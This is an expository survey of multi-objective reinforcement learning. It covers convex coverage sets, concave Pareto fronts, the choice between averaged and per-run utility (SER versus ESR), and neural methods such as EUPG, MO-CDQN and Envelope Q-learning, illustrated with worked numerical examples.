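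An exact solver is often too slow, so Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues adapted the method to approximate ones. If the solver always comes within a given fraction of the best score, then for every weighting the final set contains a policy within that fraction of the best. They tested the method on 12 road-maintenance problems, in which two contractors with three jobs each had to balance cost against traffic delays. Exact solutions took 40 minutes on average and up to three and a half hours. With a solver that was limited to 20 seconds per weight and had no accuracy guarantee, the method took under three minutes and found an optimal set 42% of the time. It returned fewer than six policies on average, compared with about nine in the exact sets.

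The black-box design has lasted because any improvement in single-reward methods carries over to it. *Optimistic Linear Support and SFs as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) still describes it as state of the art for building a convex coverage set.

### The plan that no weighting selects

Linear support never returned the original Q, even though no other plan dominates it. This is not a fault in the search. For any weight w, the three plans score:

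- P: 9w + (1 − w) = 1 + 8w
- Q: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- R: w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w

The scores of P and R always add up to 10, so the higher one is at least 5. Q always scores 4, so it loses under every weighting.

Neither P nor R alone rules Q out. Q beats P when w is below 0.375 and beats R when w is above 0.625, but no weight lets it beat both. A planner therefore can't identify policies like Q by comparing policies two at a time, as it can with Pareto-dominated ones. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, use a linear program to find the weights that give a policy its largest lead over all its rivals. For Q these are equal weights, at which it still trails its best rival by 1.

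On a graph with one district's benefit on each axis, the straight line from P to R passes through (5, 5). Q lies below this line, in a dent called a *concave region* of the front. A weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the front, so it misses every point in the dent.

The same thing happens in Deep Sea Treasure. If the weight on treasure is below about 0.128, with the rest on time, the best policy is the one-step trip to the treasure worth 1. Above 0.128, it is the 19-step trip to the treasure worth 124. The other eight treasures lie on a concave part of the Pareto front between these two, so no weight selects them. Raising the weight from 0.12 to 0.13 makes the trip 18 steps longer, while raising it from 0.13 to 1 changes nothing. This is an extreme case of the problem Hayes and colleagues describe, in which engineers must guess how changing the weights will affect behaviour.

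Barrett and Narayanan accepted the loss of undominated policies that no weighting selects. In their example, a guinea pig can run to one of four stashes of food, with amounts of hay and carrot of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). None of the four dominates another, but no weighting selects the last. They conclude that an optimal animal would never go there, which is true only if the animal's preferences are a weighted sum of the two amounts. An animal that needed at least 0.65 units of hay, and beyond that wanted as much carrot as possible, would choose the fourth stash.

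### What random choice adds

As the first section showed, a fair coin toss between P and R gives an average of (5, 5), which dominates Q. Choosing P with probability p and R otherwise gives expected benefits of (1 + 8p, 9 − 8p), and varying p produces every point on the line from P to R. Similarly, a submarine that heads for the treasure worth 124 with probability 0.59 and otherwise for the one worth 1 collects 74 on average in about 12 steps. The direct trip to the treasure worth 74 takes 17 steps.

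A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Using a coin toss to choose between policies at the start of each run makes the set of expected value vectors convex. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, prove that the set is also convex for stationary policies, even though these must choose afresh in each state and cannot remember an earlier toss. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that stationary policies gave an irregularly shaped set, and that this was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums could not find the whole front.

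The result also follows from older work on constrained MDPs, as they acknowledge. Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time that an agent spends taking action a in state s. A policy's value on each objective is the sum of d(s, a) times that objective's reward, divided by 1 − γ. The possible shares are those that satisfy linear equations balancing the flow into each state against the flow out of it. If two sets of shares satisfy the equations, so does their average. A stationary policy can reproduce that average by choosing action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Its value vector is halfway between the value vectors for the two original sets of shares.

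In White's one-state problem, an agent can toss a coin at every step to choose between actions with rewards (3, 0) and (0, 3). This policy has an expected value of (15, 15) when γ = 0.9.

Lu, Herman and Yu conclude that something other than weighted sums prevents algorithms from finding the front. Once the agent may use stochastic policies, every policy on the front is optimal for some weighting. This is consistent with the example, because the coin toss dominates Q, so Q is not on the front. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek point out that even when preferences are not weighted sums, some mixture of policies from the convex coverage set is always optimal if the user applies an increasing utility function to average outcomes. For example, an authority that cares about the district with the lower expected benefit gets 5 from the coin toss and only 4 from Q.

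### Why learners rarely find the right mixture

In practice, weights are a poor way to specify a mixture. A mixture can be optimal only at w = 0.5, where P, R and every mixture of them score exactly 5, so the weight does not specify which one to return. At w = 0.501, P scores 5.008, the even mixture 5 and R 4.992, so P wins. Lu, Herman and Yu add that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies anyway, which excludes almost the whole front. An authority that already has P and R and wants (5, 5) can calculate the probabilities with simple arithmetic. The difficulty is for learners guided only by the weights.

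They solve this by adding a bonus for randomness to every objective. The bonus is a constant α times the *entropy* of the agent's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This bonus bends the flat parts of the front into curves, so that each weighting has exactly one best policy and a small change in the weights changes the policy only slightly.

If the authority's four plans are four actions in a single decision, with α = 1 and equal weights, the best policy chooses P and R 40% of the time each, Q 15% and S 5%. Raising District 1's weight to 0.6 moves P to 70% and R to 14%, whereas an ordinary weighted sum would switch to choosing P every time. Because the agent sometimes chooses inferior plans, each district's expected reward at equal weights is about 4.7 instead of 5. A smaller α reduces this loss but brings back the sudden switches.

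The resulting neural algorithm, CAPQL, achieved higher weighted returns than earlier methods on four simulated robots, and its results varied less between training runs. On a one-legged hopping robot, a larger α made learning faster and steadier, but final performance fell at α = 0.8. Because the scores were weighted sums, these experiments are better evidence that training is stable than that the algorithm can reach a chosen mixture.

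Improving a policy is also harder with vector rewards. With one reward, an agent can improve any policy that isn't yet optimal by changing its action in a single state, without making things worse from any other state. Lu, Herman and Yu give a counterexample for two objectives, with two states and an initial policy that chooses between two actions at random in each. Any change in one state alone helps one objective and harms the other. Raising the probability of the first action by 0.1 in state 0 and 0.4 in state 1 improves both objectives by 0.4 for runs that start in state 0, but lowers the second objective by 0.4 for runs that start in state 1. An algorithm that improves one state at a time can therefore get stuck at a policy that is not on the front for either starting state.

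### Following the edges of the exact front

Li, Ju and Shroff (2025), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, found that changing a policy in one state at a time is enough to find the front if the search starts on the front and moves only between its corners. They prove that discounted problems have much the same structure as Luo and Pappas found for long-run average costs. The attainable value vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Policies at corners joined by an edge almost always differ in just one state.

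This is because edges are straight. If two policies differ in one state, gradually shifting the action probabilities from one to the other moves the value vector along a straight line. If they differ in several states, the path is curved and so can't be an edge, except in problems whose particular numbers happen to make it straight.

The algorithm uses this to search locally:

1. The planner picks any positive weights and solves one ordinary MDP, which gives a deterministic policy on the front.
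2. It evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state, and discards those that another of these neighbours dominates.
3. It builds the convex hull of the current policy and the remaining neighbours, and finds the faces that meet at the current policy.
4. It keeps each face whose points are all optimal for some strictly positive weighting. If a face fails this test, the planner checks its edges and other smaller parts separately, because they may still be on the front.
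5. It adds the new corners to a queue and repeats steps 2 to 4 for each until the queue is empty.

Li and his co-authors prove that edges on the front connect all its corners, so the search cannot miss one. With eight states and seven actions, there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours.

Linear support finds the corners but not the faces between them. With two objectives this hardly matters, since a planner can join neighbouring corners with straight lines. With three or more, the corners alone do not show which faces belong to the front. Li, Ju and Shroff give an example with four states, three actions and three objectives in which one corner touches no flat face of the front and is joined to the rest by only a single edge. The faces are useful only to someone who will accept a random choice, because every point on a face except its corners is a mixture.

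In tests with three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions, the algorithm recovered every face of the true front. Checking all deterministic policies gave the same answer but quickly became impractical with more actions. With four objectives, the algorithm also found the corners faster than linear support, whose running time rose steeply even when problems were only slightly larger. The running times differed so much that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale up to 10,000 seconds.

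The amount of computation saved probably depends on the number of objectives. By the paper's own formulas, evaluating all of a policy's neighbours takes about as much work as solving an ordinary MDP from scratch, which linear support does at each step. Most of the reduction therefore comes from not recalculating the corner weights, which takes a lot of computation with four objectives but very little with two.

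These tests also used tiny problems. In random problems with 10 to 50 states, the number of corners grew roughly with the cube of the number of states. Once the work of evaluating neighbours is included, doubling the number of states multiplies the total work by about 128. The planner also needs exact transition probabilities and rewards. Li and colleagues leave unknown environments to future work, and warn that errors in evaluating policies could lead the search to the wrong front.

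### When the missing policies matter

These results about convexity assume that the agent may choose at random and that the user judges average outcomes. Deschamps and colleagues suggest that a fleet of self-driving cars could choose routes partly at random so that they do not all jam the same road. But a hospital or a dam operator may need a deterministic policy, and the best one available can then lie in a dent in the Pareto front, where no weighting selects it.

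Averages can also hide what happens in each run. Deschamps and colleagues discuss a method by Vamplew and colleagues that picks one deterministic policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. With this method, the delivery firm with two large clients might serve only client A in half of the runs and only client B in the rest. The clients are treated equally on average, but in every run one of them receives nothing and may cancel its contract. Likewise, however the authority's coin lands, one district gets 1, while Q guarantees each district 4.

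The authority can sometimes share the benefits without choosing a plan at random. If the figures are weekly benefits and it can switch plans every week, alternating between P and R gives each district 10 over two weeks, compared with 8 under Q. Q is better for the worse-off district only if the authority must commit to one plan or a district cannot wait a week for its turn.

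## Trade-offs judged on average or in each run, from 2013

Some users would accept a policy that is fair only on average, such as one that tosses a coin to decide which of two clients to serve, and others would not. A designer therefore needs to know whether the user judges outcomes on average or in each run before deciding which policies to look for.

### Starting from the front or from the user

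Much early research took the Pareto front to be the solution by definition, which Hayes and colleagues call the axiomatic approach. The survey by Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in 2013, proposed a *utility-based* approach instead. As Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, put it, the designer should derive the kind of solution from what they know about the user's utility. Hayes and colleagues, whose advice to start from the user's preferences follows this approach, set out what each combination of utility function and permitted policies requires:

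| Utility function | Random choice allowed? | If the function is known | If it is not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Makes no difference | One deterministic stationary policy | A convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | No | One deterministic policy that may depend on the past | A policy for every value vector on the Pareto front |
| Any increasing function | Yes | A random mixture of deterministic stationary policies | A convex coverage set, whose policies the user can mix |

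Only one of the six cases requires the agent to find the whole front. In the others, a smaller set saves computation and leaves the user with fewer options to compare. Designers often know something about the utility function. For instance, if every objective is a quantity of goods to buy or sell at market prices, the function is a weighted sum.

The best argument for computing the whole front is that it requires few assumptions. A designer who wrongly assumes a weighted sum will discard compromises such as the transport plan Q, which gives each district 4. People also discover their preferences by looking at results. Hayes and colleagues imagine planners who treat a city's pollution as one objective, then see on a map that their policies pollute the area around a school. This is a reason to look at a wide range of policies, although the planners could not have seen the problem on any front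 until they made the school's air a separate objective.

The front can also omit the policy a user wants, because its vectors are averages over many runs. If the authority may choose between plans by coin toss, Q is no longer on the front, but it is still the best plan for an authority that cares about the worse-off district in each run. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proposes a different kind of dominance for users who judge single runs. The bottom row of the table has the same limitation, because mixing policies is a safe solution only for users who judge averages.

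### Averaging first or scoring first

Let **G** be the return vector of one run, **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + … There are two ways to combine it with a utility function u:

- *Scalarised expected return* (SER): u(E[**G**])
- *Expected scalarised return* (ESR): E[u(**G**)]

SER averages the return vectors over many runs and then applies the utility function. ESR applies the utility function to each run's return vector and then averages the results. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, as the previous section showed, but with other utility functions it can change which policy is best.

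In the delivery example from Deschamps and colleagues, each delivery earns (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the client, and the utility is the smaller of the two totals. Suppose each run has ten deliveries and rewards are not discounted.

| Policy | Average deliveries | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the clients | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Toss one coin per run and serve only that client | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
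| Toss a coin for every delivery | (5, 5) | 5 | about 3.77 |

All three policies have the same value vector, so SER scores them equally. When one coin flip decides the whole run, one client gets nothing, so every run has a utility of 0. With a coin flip for each delivery, the split is exactly even in only about a quarter of runs. Client A's total differs from 5 by 1.23 on average, so the smaller total averages 3.77.

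Whether ESR favours balance depends on the utility function. If the firm's utility were the larger of the two totals, flipping one coin per run would score 10 under ESR and 5 under SER. In general, variation between runs lowers the ESR score when extra reward brings diminishing returns and raises it when returns are increasing.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice between SER and ESR with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, so SER is appropriate. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well, so ESR is appropriate. ESR can therefore be the right choice even for a policy that runs many times. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that maximises speed for half the year and comfort for the other half. Its yearly averages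 meet the owner's minimum for both, but it never meets both minimums on the same day.

Whether to judge trade-offs on average or in each run can also depend on whose utility counts. A patient will probably have a treatment once and cares about that outcome, while a hospital that gives the treatment to thousands of people may care about the averages.

### Adding the accrued reward to the state

The ordinary Bellman equation relies on the fact that past rewards do not affect which future is best. Whatever the agent has already earned is a constant added to every option. With a non-linear utility function, this is no longer true:

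max E[u(**R**⁻ + **R**⁺)] ≠ u(**R**⁻) + max E[u(**R**⁺)]

Here **R**⁻ is the accrued reward and **R**⁺ is the reward still to come. Suppose the firm has one delivery left. The possible rewards, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each have a utility of 0 on their own, so an ordinary update ranks them equally. But if client A has had five deliveries and client B four, delivering to B raises the utility from 4 to 5, while delivering to A leaves it at 4. If B were ahead instead, delivering to A would be the right choice, even with the truck at the same depot.

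The remedy is to include the accrued reward in the state, and usually the time as well. The agent can then treat the two situations differently. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, also replace each step's reward with the amount by which it raises the utility:

u(**R**⁻ + **r**) − u(**R**⁻)

In the delivery problem, this reward is 1 when the truck serves whichever client is behind and 0 otherwise. The rewards add up to the final utility over a run, so any standard single-reward algorithm can maximise ESR. An earlier method gave the whole utility as one reward at the end of the run, so the agent received feedback less often.

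The drawback is that there are many more states. With one depot and two clients, ten deliveries produce 55 combinations of time and accrued reward at which the firm must decide. With five clients, there are 2,002. If rewards can take any value, the agent may never see the same accrued reward twice, so it has to generalise from similar cases.

### Expected utility policy gradient

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) introduced *expected utility policy gradient* (EUPG), the first learning algorithm designed for ESR. In the paper's illustration of the problem, someone must gather fish and firewood before a feast. Each attempt at the river catches a fish with probability 0.1, and each attempt in the woods yields a piece of wood with probability 0.9. Moving between the two places takes one step. Grilling a fish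 takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the number of fish that can be grilled.

A cook at the river with five steps left and two fish should leave at once, because the remaining four steps could yield the four pieces of wood needed. If the cook has no fish, it is better to keep fishing for another step or two.

EUPG adapts *policy gradient*, a method in which a neural network outputs the probability of each action. After a run, the ordinary algorithm adjusts the network to make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. EUPG makes two changes. It weights every action by the utility of the whole run, including rewards from before the action, and it gives the network the accrued reward as an input. The network learns by reducing the loss

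L = −Σ u(**R**⁻ + **R**⁺) log π(a | s, **R**⁻, t)

where the sum runs over the time steps t.

To separate the effects of the two changes, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé compared EUPG with versions that lacked one or both, averaging over 16 training runs. In the fishing problem, the versions that received the accrued reward as an input did much better than those without it. A version that had this input but ignored past rewards when calculating utility learned slightly faster at first, then levelled off, and full EUPG slowly overtook it.

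In a randomly generated problem with 100 states and four objectives, however, including past rewards in the utility was essential, but giving the agent its accrued reward as an extra input made little difference to the final score and slowed learning a little. How much an agent gains from remembering its accrued reward therefore depends on the problem. The cook's next action depends heavily on the number of fish already caught, whereas in the random problem the past has less influence on which action is best.

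### Learning the distribution of returns

EUPG can learn from a run only after finishing it, and it needs fresh runs after every update. Many single-reward algorithms avoid this by training a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return still to come. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that for ESR, the agent needs to know which return vectors are possible and how likely each one is, not just their average.

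Mathieu Reymond and colleagues published multi-objective categorical actor-critic (MOCAC) in 2023. Its critic estimates the probability of each possible return vector, so the agent can calculate expected utility in the middle of a run. According to *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025), this allows more frequent and more stable updates than EUPG does.

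Chouaki and colleagues' own method, MO-CDQN, does without a separate policy network. It divides the range of possible returns on each objective into evenly spaced points, which together form a grid of return vectors. For every action, a network estimates the probability of each point on the grid. The agent chooses an action as follows:

1. It adds the accrued reward to every point on the grid.
2. It applies the utility function to each of the resulting vectors.
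3. It averages these utilities for each action, weighted by the estimated probabilities.
4. It picks an action at random, favouring those with a higher average.

To learn, the agent picks a stored step and looks up the predicted distribution for the next state. It discounts that distribution, shifts it by the reward received, and moves the network's estimate towards the result. Because the stored steps can come from any policy, the agent, unlike EUPG, can reuse old experience.

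A small test shows why the distribution of returns matters. One action leads to (3, 3) for certain, and another leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. The utility is the product of the two returns. The risky action's average return is (5, 5), whose product is 25, but its utility is 0 in every run. The safe action's utility is always 9, so it is better under ESR. MO-CDQN estimated the probabilities of the two risky outcomes as 52% and 48%. It solved the problem, as did EUPG and MOCAC, but a Q-learner that stored only average vectors failed.

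Chouaki and colleagues then used a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the crew must repay a debt, with a fee for lateness and a severe penalty for returning with too little. MO-CDQN found a better policy in 100,000 steps than EUPG or MOCAC found in 200,000.

They also tested five utility functions on Fruit Tree Navigation, in which the agent goes left or right at each branch of a tree and receives a reward vector at the end. For each function, MO-CDQN trained for 500,000 steps, and EUPG and MOCAC trained for a million. A shared version of MO-CDQN trained five learners at once, one for each function, on the same 500,000 steps. The table gives the best score from five training runs.

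| Utility function | MO-CDQN | Shared MO-CDQN | EUPG | MOCAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger return | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Smaller return | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.471 | 0.285 |
| Product of returns | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.296 | 0.135 |
| Weighted sum of sorted returns | 0.486 | 0.489 | 0.482 | 0.481 |
| Minus squared distance from an ideal | −4.33 | −4.51 | −4.35 | −4.38 |

The shared version needed far less experience to do about as well as the others on most functions. The comparison mainly measures how efficiently each algorithm searches. It is a weak test of how well they handle ESR, because nothing in the tree happens by chance, so SER and ESR agree for every deterministic policy, and the accrued reward is zero until the end.

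The grid also limits the method to a few objectives. With 11 points per objective, it has 121 points for two objectives and about 1.8 million for six, and the network must estimate a probability for each point and each action. Chouaki and colleagues acknowledge that their method and MOCAC compete with EUPG only when there are few objectives. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) criticises both EUPG and MOCAC for high variance, slow learning and many settings to tune.

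### What a guarantee costs

None of these tests proves that a neural method will come close to the best policy. For ESR, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, by Peng, Tian and Fain, extends the Bellman equation to include time and accrued reward, and uses it to approximate the best policy with a provable limit on the error.

Computation is the main obstacle. If rewards can take any value, a planner cannot keep a table of every accrued reward, so it has to round them, and the rounding errors add up over a run. Suppose a run has ten steps, each objective earns between 0 and 1 per step, and each total must be accurate to within 0.1. The error per step can then be at most 0.01, which requires about 1,000 levels for each objective. Two objectives have a million combinations for every state and time step, and three have a billion. The utility function must also change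 gradually, because if it jumps at a threshold, a tiny rounding error can turn a success into a failure.

### Why Q-learning struggles with averages

Adding the accrued reward to the state solves the problem for ESR because each run has its own utility. Under SER, the best action in one run can depend on what happens in other runs. When transitions involve chance, a learner that chooses actions state by state can't account for this.

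Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, studied this in a small problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly directly, fly indirectly or teleport, and these options differ in travel time and risk of failure. The user wants the fastest policy that succeeds in at least 88% of runs. The 88% requirement makes sense only as an average over many runs, since a single run either succeeds or fails.

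The best of the nine deterministic policies is to fly out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Flying out indirectly and returning directly is just as reliable but takes 19.9 units on average. A Q-learner whose state included the expected accrued reward found the best policy in only one of 20 training runs and settled on the slower one in 13.

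At planet B, the learner wrongly chooses the direct flight home because it succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold, and is faster than the indirect flight. But a ship that flies directly both ways succeeds in only 81% of runs, because only 90% of ships that fly out directly reach B. The learner at B has no information about the ships that never arrived, and its accrued reward for success is zero whichever route it took there. Once it has settled on the direct flight home, it can meet the threshold only by flying out indirectly.

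Noise in the learner's estimates adds to the problem. Each run shifts them slightly, and near a threshold a small error can make a bad policy look acceptable. In one training run, a lucky streak made flying directly both ways look like the best policy. Gradually reducing the learning rate to zero removes most of this noise. Ding and colleagues tried three remedies for the planet B problem, with and without this reduction. The table shows how many of 20 training runs ended with the best policy.

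| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| A penalty for each failed flight | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics on runs that miss the current state | 15 | 20 |
| Choosing a complete policy at the start | 14 | 20 |

With standard Q-learning, reducing the noise only made the learner choose the same wrong policy every time. The other methods had perfect scores, but they also had limitations. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the failure penalty, the learner with that penalty never found the best policy, although they tested this only with a constant learning rate. When they changed the travel times so that a different policy was best, the learner with extra statistics failed in all 20 runs at either learning rate. Choosing a complete policy in advance avoids the problem at B, but the learner has to try every policy, and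 there are about 3.5 billion of them with three actions and 20 states.

Ding and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy at once, although most produce stochastic policies. Another option is to optimise the shares of time the agent spends on each action in each state (described in the previous section), because these determine the averages directly.

Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) prove that one learning algorithm falls short of the best utility by at most an amount roughly proportional to LKDS√(A/T), where K, S, A and T are the numbers of objectives, states, actions and steps. D measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, and L measures how steeply the utility function can change. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps, and so does keeping it the same when the number of states doubles. The guarantee doesn't cover a hard threshold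 like the one in Space Traders, because the utility jumps there and no finite L exists.

### Caring about single runs and averages together

Some users care about both the average and each run. Kim and colleagues score each run with one or more functions, average the scores, and then apply another function to the averages. ESR and SER are special cases of this method. They tested it on a simulated taxi with two groups of passengers, using policies learned from a fixed set of recorded data. The ESR policy served both groups in every run, while the SER policy served one group per run and balanced them only across runs. Intermediate settings produced a blend of these behaviours. In one situation where the taxi had already served the first group three times, the ESR policy switched to the second group and the SER policy continued with the first.

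In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third criterion, which applies the utility function to each step's reward and then adds up the results. In their example, three employees share three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose can cause harm within a day, while smaller doses can cause harm over a month or years. An employer who used only one criterion would overlook some of these dangers.

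In their simulation, each criterion produced a different schedule. ESR rotated the workers so that each stayed near the monthly limit, though they sometimes exceeded the daily one. SER protected the two most experienced workers but not the third. The step-by-step criterion mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the three utilities, and the resulting schedule gave the least experienced worker the most toxic task even more often than SER did.

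They conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, because no schedule can keep everyone safe. The experiment was only a proof of concept, with three training runs per method. The utility functions probably also contribute to the sacrifice. They add up the workers' scores, so an agent can let one worker's score fall to zero and still keep two thirds of the maximum on every timescale.

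## Neural networks that cover every weighting, from 2016

If utility is a weighted sum, SER and ESR are equivalent, so an agent doesn't need to track its accrued reward or learn a distribution of returns. This is one reason most neural methods assume weighted sums. But there are infinitely many weightings, and training a network for just one can take millions of steps.

In 2016, Hossam Mossalam and colleagues combined optimistic linear support, which chooses the weights to try next, with *deep Q-learning*. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, so an agent can work from images and other inputs that have too many possible states to list. Their method trains a separate network at each corner weight, and the networks together approximate a convex coverage set (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).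 It solved the small Deep Sea Treasure problem with images as input.

### One network with the weights as an input

Abels and colleagues trained a single network for all weightings by giving it the weights **w** as an input along with the state s. For each action a, the network outputs a vector **Q**(s, a, **w**), which estimates the return on every objective if the agent takes that action and then follows the best policy for **w**. The agent picks the action with the highest **w**·**Q**(s, a, **w**), so the user can change the policy by entering different weights.

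They designed the network for weights that change while the agent is working, such as when the price of fuel rises. In their test problem, Minecart, a cart digs two kinds of ore at five mines, sells them at its base and uses fuel on the way. The weights act as prices. The possible weights divide into seven regions, each with a different best policy. If fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing.

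A network trained only on current prices can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore train it on each stored step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights picked at random from those it has met before. Deep Q-learning trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of recent steps, so a cart that has spent weeks digging one ore has few examples of digging the other. To address this, they add a second buffer that stores complete runs and gives priority to those whose return vectors are far apart.

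The researchers measured regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the one the agent achieved. When prices changed every 50,000 steps, the new network with both buffers had an average regret of 0.180. An ordinary network trained only on the current prices had 0.324, and a growing set of separate networks, also with both buffers, had 0.191. When prices drifted continuously, the single network had 0.219 and the separate networks had 0.746, because none of the separate networks had time to learn accurate values before the prices changed. The second buffer made almost no difference to the single network under drifting prices, which already gave it varied experience.

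### Envelope Q-learning

The network that Abels and colleagues trained can learn a good policy under one weighting and fail to use it under another. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced Envelope Q-learning to address this.

After a step from state s to s′ with reward **r**, a Q-learner moves its old estimate towards a target. For the network of Abels and colleagues, the target is

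**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, **w**), where a\* is the action that maximises **w**·**Q**(s′, a, **w**).

Envelope Q-learning also searches over other weights **w**′:

**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, **w**\*), where a\* and **w**\* are the action and weights **w**′ that maximise **w**·**Q**(s′, a, **w**′).

The user's weights **w** still score the options. The other weights only bring more options into consideration.

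Suppose a bus agent is learning for weights of 0.7 on District 1 and 0.3 on District 2. It earns (1, 0) and reaches a stop where the network's best plan for these weights is worth (6, 3), which scores 5.1. While training on equal weights, the agent already found a plan from the same stop worth (8, 6), which scores 7.4 under the 0.7 and 0.3 weights. Without discounting, the ordinary target is (1, 0) + (6, 3) = (7, 3), and the Envelope target is (1, 0) + (8, 6) = (9, 6). The Envelope target lets the agent use the better plan immediately instead of rediscovering it for these weights.

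The algorithm trains as follows:

1. At the start of each run, the agent draws random weights. It usually takes the action with the highest weighted value, sometimes takes a random one, and stores every step.
2. It samples a batch of stored steps and, separately, a batch of new weights.
3. It pairs every step with every weighting and calculates the Envelope target for each pair, searching over all actions and all the weights in the batch.
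4. It adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the targets.

The third step reuses experience under weights that the agent was not following when it collected the data. This is valid because the reward vector and the next state depend only on what the agent did. With 100 stored steps and 8 weightings, the agent gets 800 training examples without acting in the environment again.

The network's error combines two parts:

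L = (1 − λ)‖**y** − **Q**‖² + λ|**w**·**y** − **w**·**Q**|

The first part compares whole vectors, and the second compares only weighted scores. Yang and colleagues begin with λ = 0 so that the network learns realistic return vectors. They then gradually raise λ to 1, because the best vector can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes the first part hard to minimise.

Each exact Envelope update provably multiplies the largest error in the weighted scores by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the best score for every weighting. The vectors themselves need not converge. At equal weights, for example, the transport plans P (9, 1) and R (1, 9) both score 5, and the proof allows either. The proof also assumes a search over all possible weights, whereas the neural version searches only those in its batch.

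The table compares average results over five training runs for Envelope and for the earlier network and its second buffer. Coverage combines the share of the convex coverage set that the agent found with the share of the agent's solutions that belong to the set. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Measure | Earlier network | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Coverage | 0.989 | 0.994 |
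| Fruit Tree Navigation, 64 outcomes | Coverage | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant-booking dialogue | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Average utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

The difference on Deep Sea Treasure is negligible. The difference on Super Mario is large, but Envelope's results there also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 147. Yang and colleagues left optimistic linear support out of the fruit tree and Mario tests because computing its corner weights is impractical with more than three objectives.

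A trained Envelope agent can also estimate a user's weights from a single reward number, by trying different weights and keeping those that earn the most reward. In one fruit-tree test, where only protein counted, it put 96% of the weight on protein after 15 runs. In Super Mario, with 100 runs for each of five hidden goals, it gave the right objective the largest weight for three of them, but it put the most weight on coins when the goal was to defeat enemies.

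### Four successors

Envelope compares every action, so it cannot control a robot whose motors accept any torque within a range. Jie Xu and colleagues designed PGMORL (2020) for such robots. PGMORL keeps a population of policies and trains each on a weighted sum of the rewards with a single-reward algorithm. After each round, a prediction model estimates how much each policy would improve under various weights, and PGMORL continues with the pairs of policy and weights that should extend the front most.

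Hu and Luo (2024) argue in *PA2D-MORL* that the predictions are a weak point, because wrong ones can keep training stuck in one region for a long time. They instead calculate the weights from the policy's own gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network raises one objective fastest. Suppose the gradients for speed and energy efficiency are (2, 0) and (0, 1). With equal weights, speed improves four times as fast as efficiency. Hu and Luo choose the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, here 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for efficiency. The combined gradient is then (0.4, 0.8), and both objectives improve at the same rate, 0.8. If the shortest combined gradient has length zero, no small change improves every objective at once.

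Their method had a higher average hypervolume than PGMORL on all seven simulated robots. The average was 18% higher on a two-legged walker and 14% higher on a humanoid, but on the HalfCheetah robot the difference was far smaller than the variation between training runs.

PD-MORL, which Toygun Basaklar and colleagues published in 2023, returns to a single network that takes the weights as an input. It adds a term to the value update that aligns the value vector with the weights. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes this term as a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. With equal weights, it is 1 for the transport plan Q (4, 4) and 0.78 for P (9, 1), even though P has the higher weighted sum. The term therefore draws the network towards returns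 that are in proportion to the weights.

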